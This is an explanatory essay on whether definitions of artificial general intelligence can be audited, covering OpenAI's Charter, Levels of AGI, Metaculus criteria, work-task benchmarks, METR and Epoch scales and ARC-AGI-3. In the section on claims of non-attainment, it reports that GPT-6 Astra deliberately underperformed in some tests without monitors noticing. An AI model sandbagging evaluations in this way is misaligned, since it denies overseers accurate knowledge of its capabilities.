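# Operational definitions of general AI capability that could be audited

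## What makes a definition of general capability auditable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can, or better. Some definitions of AGI are based on economic output, some on comparing a machine's abilities one by one with an educated adult's, and some on how efficiently a system learns things that are new to it. Companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and for years a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to its arrival. So it matters whether an outsider could test a system against one of these definitions and hold the developer to the result.

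An operational definition states the test, the conditions and the result that decide whether something falls under it. For example, drink-driving law specifies the substance, the measuring instrument and the limit, so two police officers working independently will reach the same verdict on the same breath sample. General intelligence has no operational definition that all sides accept.

The launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrated the gap. Greg Brockman, the company's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term"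 (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The Swiss newspaper Blick commented in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

### The Charter definition under test

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019. Suppose an auditor has this definition and full access to Astra, and must answer yes or no to whether Astra meets it.

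The first problem is that the Charter doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with. A system might draft contracts better than a trainee but worse than a senior partner, and the Charter gives no reason to prefer either as the standard. The auditor also has to decide whether the human may use software, including AI.

If a definition refers to economically valuable work, the auditor also needs to know which jobs count. Plumbing is economically valuable, for example, but a language model cannot do it. Leaving out physical jobs makes the definition much easier to meet, but if they count, a system that can only do computer work may be unable to meet it, however good it is. The list of jobs also needs a date. Once machines do bookkeeping for almost nothing, bookkeeping loses much of its economic value, so a system could lose credit for that work because it had taken it over.

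"Most" needs a unit, because the Charter's wording could mean most occupations or most labour. In a hypothetical economy of ten occupations, a system might outperform the workers in six that together employ 30% of the workforce. It would meet the definition if we count occupations, but not if we count labour.

The Charter does not specify how much human supervision a "highly autonomous" system may have. A person might only set the goal and read the final draft, or might approve every step. The Charter also omits cost. A system that does better work than an accountant at ten times the fee has outperformed a human in one sense, but employers would be unlikely to use it.

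The launch figures do not settle the matter for an auditor. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The OSWorld score was compared with the 65.7% scored by OpenAI's previous model, but the Charter calls for a comparison with people. OpenAI also has a benchmark of real occupational tasks, GDPval, but Blick found no single value in the launch material that would decide the question.

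OpenAI wrote the sentence to explain its mission, and it works for that purpose but fails when someone treats it as a threshold. The mission can be stated without defining AGI at all, as Altman (2026) does in *Our principles*.

### What a complete definition contains

In psychology, a construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure. Reasoning, for example, is a construct, while 31 out of 40 on a set of puzzles is a score, and it takes separate evidence to show that the score reflects the construct. A battery is a set of tests given together to cover a range of abilities. For AI systems, a definition must also specify the harness, the software that controls a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test, because the model's name alone does not identify what is being tested. Business Standard reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments,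 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

Evaluation, auditing and certification also need to be kept separate. Anyone with access to a system, including its developer, can evaluate it by running tests and reporting the scores. An external auditor checks a claim against a definition by determining whether the tested system is the one the claim covers, whether the tests were run under the stated conditions, and whether the scores support the conclusion. A certifier has the authority to declare that the system meets the definition, and the declaration has consequences. Astra was evaluated extensively, mostly by OpenAI, but nobody had to certify it. The American review of the model was voluntary and explicitly carried no preclearance power, and Europe has no pre-release check, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has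 arrived*.

An auditable definition fills in every row below. The last column holds what the Charter offers.

| Part | What the definition must fix | The Charter's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | The construct, and how broad it is | "economically valuable work" |
| Tasks | The battery, or a dated rule for drawing tasks | Nothing |
| System and conditions | Model version, harness, tools, time, budget, human help | "highly autonomous" |
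| Comparison group | Which people, with what training and tools | "humans" |
| Combining rule and pass mark | How many scores become one verdict | "outperform", "most" |
| Tolerated error | How often the procedure may wrongly pass or wrongly fail a system | Nothing |
| Authority | Who declares, who checks, who revises, and how | Nothing |

A precise number fills fewer of these rows than one might expect. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a number in November 2026. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his measure is log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss. Take a text the model has not trained on, with tokens (word fragments) x₁ to x_N, and average the surprise at each one:

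L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values of the metric mean better prediction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI says it saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8.

Anyone with the model and the text can reproduce L, so the measurement is about as clean as any in this field. But Pachocki himself said that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and that OpenAI does not know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.7. The link between the score and general capability therefore rests on which abilities have appeared at which values in the past. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's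 AI chief that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the score a good candidate for one tracking measure and describes it as essentially pretraining loss. That makes it a property of the base model, before later training and a harness add anything, so as a definition of general capability it would leave most of the table blank.

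### Claims of attainment and of non-attainment

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a stated milestone. Such a rule would give a company a strong incentive to show that its model is still within the limits, though at a product launch the same company may prefer to show that the model has reached general capability.

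A developer claims attainment, meaning that a system has reached a defined capability, to gain something such as customers, capital or a contractual right. It claims non-attainment to avoid something such as a safety duty or a pause. An auditor should therefore check whether the score is too high when the developer claims attainment, and whether it is too low when the developer claims non-attainment. A score might be too high because test questions leaked into the training data, because the developer picked tasks the model does well on, or because it presented the best of many runs as typical.

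The second job is harder because a success under honest conditions shows that the system can do the task, whereas a failure may only show that the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance, and a developer who wants the system to fail can put little effort into it without lying. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, Astra deliberately performed below its ability without the monitoring systems detecting it. If a definition of general capability requires every ability on a list, one real deficit is enough to show that a system does not meet it, but the auditor still has to establish that the deficit is real.

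The two claims also need different rules for doubtful cases, because whoever makes a claim carries the burden of proof. Suppose the pass mark is 50%, the auditor draws 200 tasks at random and the system solves 54% of them. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 61%. A careful rule would require the whole interval to lie above the pass mark for a claim of attainment, and below it for a claim of non-attainment. This interval contains the pass mark, so both claims fail, and the developer may neither advertise the capability nor escape the duty.

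That result follows from the harm each error would cause, though it can look unfair to developers because the same test goes against them twice. If a certifier wrongly grants a label, customers and investors pay for something they did not get. If a regulator wrongly accepts a claim that a system has not attained general capability, a dangerous system is released without its safeguards. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a definition meant to trigger protection early can rationally tolerate false positives that a definition for public verdicts cannot.

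### Whether evidence could ever settle the word

An old philosophical argument suggests that better systems and better tests will not make it obvious what general intelligence is, so all this bookkeeping may not be temporary. In 1956 W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality, over which competent speakers disagree without end. These concepts both describe and praise, so people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what deserves the praise.

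Intelligence fits much of the description, as the researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* illustrate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general; he treats a system's cleverness as independent of its generality. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before companies took up the term, says a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. It is hard to name a benchmark result that would make these three agree, because they are not arguing about what the models can do.

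Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular the condition that the rival parties recognise a shared model case. The paper takes from Gallie only the prediction that more capability evidence will not end the dispute by itself, which seems right.

People can audit general capability without settling the dispute over what it means. Courts can apply an age of majority of eighteen even though people disagree about what maturity is. Rudolf Carnap called this approach explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose and judging the replacement by how well it serves that purpose. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four purposes that a definition of AGI could serve. It could settle public verdicts, give people a shared vocabulary, support forecasts or trigger precautions. A definition used as shared vocabulary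 can be vaguer than one used to settle a verdict.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It proves, within a fixed set of axioms, that no notion of general intelligence is independent of the distribution of tasks, so a claim that omits the distribution is ill-posed. It also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely, meaning with no false passes and no false failures. Auditing is still possible when the auditor names the tasks, the resources and the tolerated error, because such an audit allows for mistakes. The result rules out a definition that specifies no tolerated error and a certificate presented as infallible.

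If a definition only has to fit a purpose, someone has to choose the purpose, and the dispute about intelligence becomes a dispute about who gets to choose. A developer could also pass a modest test built for one purpose and then advertise the result as "intelligence". An auditor can reduce both problems by requiring every claim to state the name and version of the definition it uses.

### The DAF-AGI framework

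Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration and innovation in Mexico, built a procedure for inspecting definitions with this problem in mind and called it DAF-AGI. The input is a candidate definition, and the output is a profile of its fitness for public verdicts. Five criteria receive a mark of high, partial or low:

- Operationalizability: could competent parties run a test and agree on the outcome?
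- Generality: does the definition require breadth, over domains fixed in advance or through transfer to unfamiliar conditions?
- Autonomy: is there an explicit position on whether the system must act on its own? Either answer earns a high mark. Silence earns a low one.
- Reference standard: is the comparison group, or other yardstick, precise enough to test?
- Stability: do revisions leave a record, apply only to future results and keep old results readable?

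A separate audit then records, without scoring, who wrote the definition, who gains from its verdicts, who certifies, what outside verification or appeal exists, and who may revise the definition. There is no total score, because high technical quality could then hide the fact that the author of a test also profits from the result.

The OpenAI Charter's definition partly meets each of the five criteria. The audit found that OpenAI wrote the definition and has financial and contractual interests both in declaring that AGI has arrived and in deferring that declaration. No one is responsible for certifying that the definition has been met, there is no appeal, and the power to revise the definition is internal and undisclosed.

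Aguilera Briones then applied six families of definition to the stylised claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family (example scored) | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Yardstick | Stability | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (composite written by the author) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
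| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined without evidence on labour |
| Levels of capability (Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No: "Emerging" only |
| Human cognitive profile (battery based on human tests) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No: serious gaps, such as long-term memory |
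| Learning of new tasks (ARC-AGI benchmarks) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No: best 2025 competition entry at 24% |
| Refusal of any single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | No verdict |

Definitions in the cognitive-profile family require a system to match a "well-educated adult" across the whole range of abilities, and the systems failed that test. The claim uses the same phrase but means only that a system beats such a person on some selected tasks. The wording therefore suggests that the systems met the stricter standard, when the evidence supports only the easier one.

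Aguilera Briones alone wrote the table's criteria, chose the definitions and scored them, and nobody has tested whether a second rater would give the same marks. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the exercise a plausibility argument. The low marks for task performance deserve particular caution because Aguilera Briones reconstructed the definition being scored. The verdicts rest on sources from 2024 and 2025 and are now dated. The 24% comes from ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since scored 62.7% on that benchmark's successor with the less generous harness.

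None of the five criteria covers tolerated error or requires a definition to specify the harness. The rule for operationalizability is also loose, because a definition earns a high mark if it states any one of a test, a measurement procedure or a threshold. ARC-AGI gets its high mark for the test. Yet when Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, said that this did not prove AGI, because the environments are closed and rule-bound in a way the world is not. That judgement may well be correct, but it means that a developer's system could score 100% without settling whether it counts as AGI.

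## Definitions built from benchmarks and work tasks

Most attempts to make general capability testable give a machine a set of tasks that people do and compare the results. They differ in how much they specify. Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote a grading scale but left the tasks for later. The forecasting site Metaculus specified nearly everything, including who settles disputes. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, each collected real paid work. The research groups METR and Epoch AI reduce many test results to a single number.

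### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems the 90th and "Exceptional" systems the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality is rated as either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is rated Superhuman but narrow, while the chatbots of 2023 are rated "Emerging AGI". The paper matches OpenAI's Charter definition with Exceptional AGI and suggests that Competent AGI is closest to what most earlier definitions meant.

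The percentiles are less precise than they look because they depend on who counts as skilled. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Under the same rule, the comparison group for chess could be everyone who knows how the pieces move or everyone who plays in tournaments. The median player in the first group would lose nearly every game to the median player in the second.

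The scale makes clear, as the Charter does not, that a system only has to be able to do the work, even if nobody has deployed it. A law against AI doctors would therefore not count against a system that could practise medicine. Autonomy has a separate scale because a company may choose to keep a capable system under close supervision.

Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks one should include, what share of them a system must master and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. Suppose an auditor assembles 1,000 cognitive tasks and a system reaches the skilled median on 850 of them. The system then meets the paper's definition of the level, which requires that performance on "most" tasks. But Morris and colleagues also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", and 85% may not be high enough. They add that finding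 tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. Up to 150 tasks in this example could serve that purpose. The developer and its critics could therefore reach opposite verdicts while both quoting the paper accurately.

The group wants a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. New tasks would make it harder to train for the test. But a system could then qualify in March and fail in June without having changed, so any verdict would need a date and a version of the task list.

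*Levels of AGI* has also drawn criticism for treating generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, attributes this objection to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who offer several grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). One of their higher grades requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. Grades describe partly general systems better, but someone still has to list the domains before anyone can determine what counts as a majority.

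Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, shows how much an author would have to specify to close the gap. Chojecki's battery contains a finite set of tasks sorted into families, a scoring rule and a target quality for each task, a rule for drawing tasks at random, a range of deliberate disturbances such as a changed web page, and a method for counting costs. The raw score for generality is then the share of families in which the system's average quality reaches that family's threshold:

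G = (number of families with average quality ≥ threshold) / (number of families)

A system that passes 13 of 20 task families scores 0.65, and anyone with the records can check the calculation. Chojecki also requires testers to disclose the random seeds and store copies of the materials so that outsiders can rerun the test. The minimum of five tasks per family is too low. If a system succeeds at 40% of a family's tasks in the long run and the threshold is 60%, it will pass at least three tasks out of five about 32% of the time. The scale has been tested only in synthetic experiments, so there is no evidence yet on which thresholds would suit real systems.

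### The Metaculus criteria

Forecasters on Metaculus predict when events will happen. The site needs rules for deciding whether they have, so its definitions of AGI read more like a contract than a research paper. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* set out the criteria for the question now known as "weakly general AI". A harder question about the "first general AI system" opened in August 2020. The prediction market Manifold copied the harder question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the Metaculus wording as it stood in March 2026, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts and the estimate was September 2032.

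Each question has four clauses, and one system must satisfy all four.

| Question | What the system must do | Difficulty in applying the clause today |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | The contest last took place in 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test the reading of ambiguous pronouns | The suggested dataset, WinoGrande, is public, so models may have trained on it |
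| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of a 2015–2020 SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | The SAT has since gone digital, and only the developer can check the training data |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | The clause does not settle whether a model that has read a guide to the game counts as learning it |
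| General | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Metaculus staff decide whether the test was well designed |
| General | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions | The link to the model now leads to an archived web page |
| General | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | The questions are public, and the pass rule has changed |
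| General | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, with one answer per problem | The problems are public |

The Loebner clause has become the least usable. The chatbot contest is no longer held, so Metaculus staff have had to work out from old transcripts what a winning standard would have been. That standard was questionable even when the contest was running. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* cites computer scientist Stuart Shieber's argument that the Loebner Prize did not meet all the principles of a well-designed prize.

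The SAT clause can still be applied in principle, because the old exams exist. But an auditor would have to search the whole training set for SAT exams, including retyped or translated copies, and few developers know exactly what their training sets contain. Metaculus also described all four weak criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person, although about three-quarters of students by definition score below the 75th percentile.

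Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified", so it should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress during the game. This rule is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs behind a single interface. In 2026, though, a normal AI product is a language model that calls other software, so the developer and the auditor would have to agree on where the system ends. A model seems to break the rule if it hands the Atari game to a separate game-playing program and then reports the result. It is less clear whether the model breaks the rule if it writes that program itself during the test.

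The biggest weakness for an audit is how the questions resolve. Either a direct demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developer that its system meets the criteria is enough. If people dispute the weak question, the person who wrote it picks two AI experts and the three of them vote. These rules are reasonable for a forecasting game, but in a commercial dispute they would let a developer supply the decisive evidence about its own product.

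Even the wording of the criteria varies between sites. Manifold promises to follow the same criteria as Metaculus, but its copy of the MMLU clause requires at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average, while the Metaculus text of March 2026 requires only the average. A system that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would meet the Metaculus clause but not Manifold's.

### Tests built from paid work

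Two benchmarks now try to sample the economically valuable work that OpenAI's Charter refers to. OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within those sectors, it includes the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, each with a request, any necessary files and a finished product.

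*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses finished projects that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, and each came with the original brief and the work that the freelancer had delivered.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
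| Coverage | 44 occupations | 23 of Upwork's 64 categories |
| Size | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled work | Trained evaluators and subject experts, who compare the AI's work with the human reference |
| Standard | At least as good as the expert's work | A reasonable client would accept it |
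| Best result at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Both groups published in autumn 2025 and claimed to measure economically valuable work, yet the best systems did about twenty times better on GDPval than on the freelance projects. Much of the gap must come from the choice of tasks. The freelance projects take four times as long on average, and many of them end in a video, a 3D model or a playable game. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. GDPval also includes design files and video, but the two samples are clearly different. Aguilera Briones argues that hidden choices like these largely determine whether a system meets a definition. The two benchmarks are a clear example, since a developer in 2025 could have cited GDPval to say that its model was close to matching experts at valuable work, while a critic could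 have cited the freelance projects to say that it failed at nearly all of it.

Neither sample comes close to covering the whole economy. Both leave out physical work and tasks that require dealing with other people. GDPval also excludes work that relies on proprietary software or unwritten knowledge, and it gives the model the full context in one message, whereas an employee often has to work out what the boss wants. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) extends the coverage with 83 tasks from 36 more occupations. Its median task takes an expert 4 hours, against 2.34 hours in GDPval, which suggests that a few very long tasks account for much of GDPval's 7-hour average.

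Grading is where I would expect most disputes between a developer and an auditor to begin, if money depended on the result.

GDPval's graders spent over an hour on each comparison but agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The comparisons were also not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have recognised some models by their style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

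Scale Labs reports a much higher agreement rate for the Remote Labor Index, 94.4% using majority votes from three evaluators, but this is weak evidence that the evaluators can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work. Nearly every project failed when the benchmark launched, and people who reject almost everything will agree almost all the time. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random, they would agree on about 95%. In GDPval, where wins and losses were closer to even, random choices between better and worse would agree only about half the time. An auditor should therefore ask how often the Remote Labor Index evaluators agree on the projects that at least one of them accepted.

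The unit of counting also matters. GDPval's 47.6% is the share of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables that graders rated as good as or better than the expert's. The paper also reports that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks". Both statements may be true if they count different things, but they would give opposite verdicts with a pass mark of 50%. The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem. Its projects cost $633 on average but the median was $200, so a system could complete most of them and earn a small part of the total money.

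Results on the freelance projects have risen quickly. Import AI (2026) puts the best score at 16.1% in July 2026, up from 2.5% the previous October. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* credits that score to Anthropic's Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. With around 230 projects, the 95% confidence interval for the top score runs from about 11% to 21%, so the improvement is much too large to be luck. Some of it may come from the harness, the software around the model. The Center's announcement, quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, says that the newer models had stronger harnesses. Setup also affects GDPval scores, but less, with a better prompt alone raising GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

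### Scales that combine many results

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asks how long a task a model can handle. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it, so a model that finishes a four-hour task in two minutes gets credit for four hours. METR times people on the tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that decline:

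p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β is 0.7, its predicted success rate is 80% only on tasks of about 4 hours. A definition based on time horizons therefore has to state both the success rate and the task length. It would also need a broader set of tasks, because METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

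METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that are too hard for it. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the fitted curve still gives an estimate, but it depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumption that success keeps falling in the same way as tasks get longer. Estimates also depend on statistical choices. When METR corrected its analysis in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

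The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with a different problem, which is that nobody has run every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the model's score from the gap between C and D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Schools can use the same method to compare pupils who took different exams, as long as enough pupils took some of the same ones. A new model can get a high rating from hard benchmarks without being tested on the old, easy ones, so the index is useful for tracking progress over several years. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model in its title a rating of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

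However, a model's score depends on the whole collection of data. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's older model o1 a score of 142.3, while a later Epoch table gives it 142.7. That difference does not matter for a trend line, but if a contract had set the threshold at 142.5, o1 would have met it only in the later table. Using the index as a definition would require freezing the benchmarks, the data and the fitting method. A single number also does not show which abilities produced it, so a system could reach the threshold despite a serious weakness.

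### How test sets wear out

A fixed test is easier to audit, but it ages as models improve. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects that human reviewers had screened. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These were the most suspicious problems, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500.

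OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. That exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel out. If the 82 faulty tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the expected one, an excellent programmer might score around 84%, and a model that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher.

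The hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, became too easy even faster. When Epoch launched this level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems in Tier 4. By September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best systems. This took fourteen months from launch, which is less time than it can take to draft a law.

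A definition can still use a saturated benchmark. If the pass mark is 90% and several systems score 98%, they have all passed, even though the test cannot rank them. Errors and leaks are worse, because they make a pass less reliable evidence of capability. A contract that named the original version of FrontierMath would also have left its parties arguing over whether the correction applied to them.

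### Fixed tests or descriptions of tasks

A description of the task avoids some of this wear. Metaculus's robot clause accepts "a sufficiently similar demonstration", so it can still apply if the Ferrari kit becomes unavailable. The median skilled adult in *Levels of AGI* doesn't depend on any dataset either. But someone then has to decide whether a different kit is similar enough, or whether a report is as good as the median analyst's, and two honest judges may disagree. A fixed test settles most of those questions before anyone knows which system will take it, while a description leaves many of them until the judges can see whom the decision will help.

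A fixed test is the better starting point when a verdict affects payments or legal duties. An outsider can rerun it, find its errors and show how much they changed the result, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified did. The definition has to include a plan for replacing the test from the beginning, because by the time the test stops being useful, the developer will know which replacement favors its system.

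Replacing a test without changing the standard is hard. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) counts two test batteries as equivalent only if they differ in trivial ways, such as the order of the tasks or the units of cost, so a set of new questions would not qualify. For batteries that are merely similar, Chojecki shows that a system's results can differ only by a limited amount, provided that performance changes smoothly from one battery to another. Nobody has yet measured the distances between real benchmarks. The practical substitute is to give the old and new tests to the same systems for a while and check whether the verdicts match.

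The Remote Labor Index already combines the two approaches. Its evaluators use a fixed set of projects, most of them private, but they apply a standard described in terms that would fit new projects equally well. Replacing the projects would not be very expensive. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 per project, or about $22,500 for the 550 initially collected, before the cost of reviewing them. Keeping the projects private protects them from leaks but prevents outsiders from finding mistakes, so an auditor would need confidential access.

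The meaning of the description can also change. A reasonable client may accept different work in 2030 than in 2026, after several years of buying work from machines. One safeguard would be to keep a sample of old deliverables with their original grades and have each new group of evaluators regrade them. If the new group accepts far more or far less of the old work, the standard has changed, and the auditor can measure by how much.

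## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, and how the set-up changes the score

Exams and samples of paid work measure what a system can already do, and a developer can often raise the score by training the system on more work of the same kind. François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that such scores reveal little about intelligence. Unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at a task even if it can hardly cope with anything new.

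Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. The measure has to allow for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two people who have never seen a chessboard reach the same standard, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They would be evenly matched, but the first learned far more efficiently.

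ARC Prize now defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This turns what Chollet treated as a matter of degree into a pass mark set at human level. Nobody can test every skill a human can acquire, so any practical test has to use a sample. Aguilera Briones warns that the ARC-AGI sample may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

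### Games without instructions

The current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games that ARC Prize's designers made for it. According to the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, then use both to copy a pattern.

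The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar objects so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. The game also waits for each move, so quick reactions give no advantage. The first level is easy and shows the basics of the game, while later levels combine several rules.

ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize runs over the internet at some risk of leaks. It keeps the other 55 fully private for a competition. Public scores are weaker evidence because developers can prepare for those games. ARC Prize showed this by releasing a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

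### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. Most games had ten or more players, and each person had one attempt of at most 30 minutes.

For each level, ARC Prize sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. If the number of finishers is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. People who did not finish the level do not affect its baseline. Only two of the 12 people who played the public game sp80 finished its last level, so the baseline there comes from the one who took more actions, who still did better than the other ten testers.

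ARC Prize calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). The formula for a single level is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI took. If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that also takes 40 scores 100%, one that takes 50 scores 64%, and one that takes 80 scores 25%. Because the ratio is squared, a system that wins by trying things at random gets almost no credit. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a system spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

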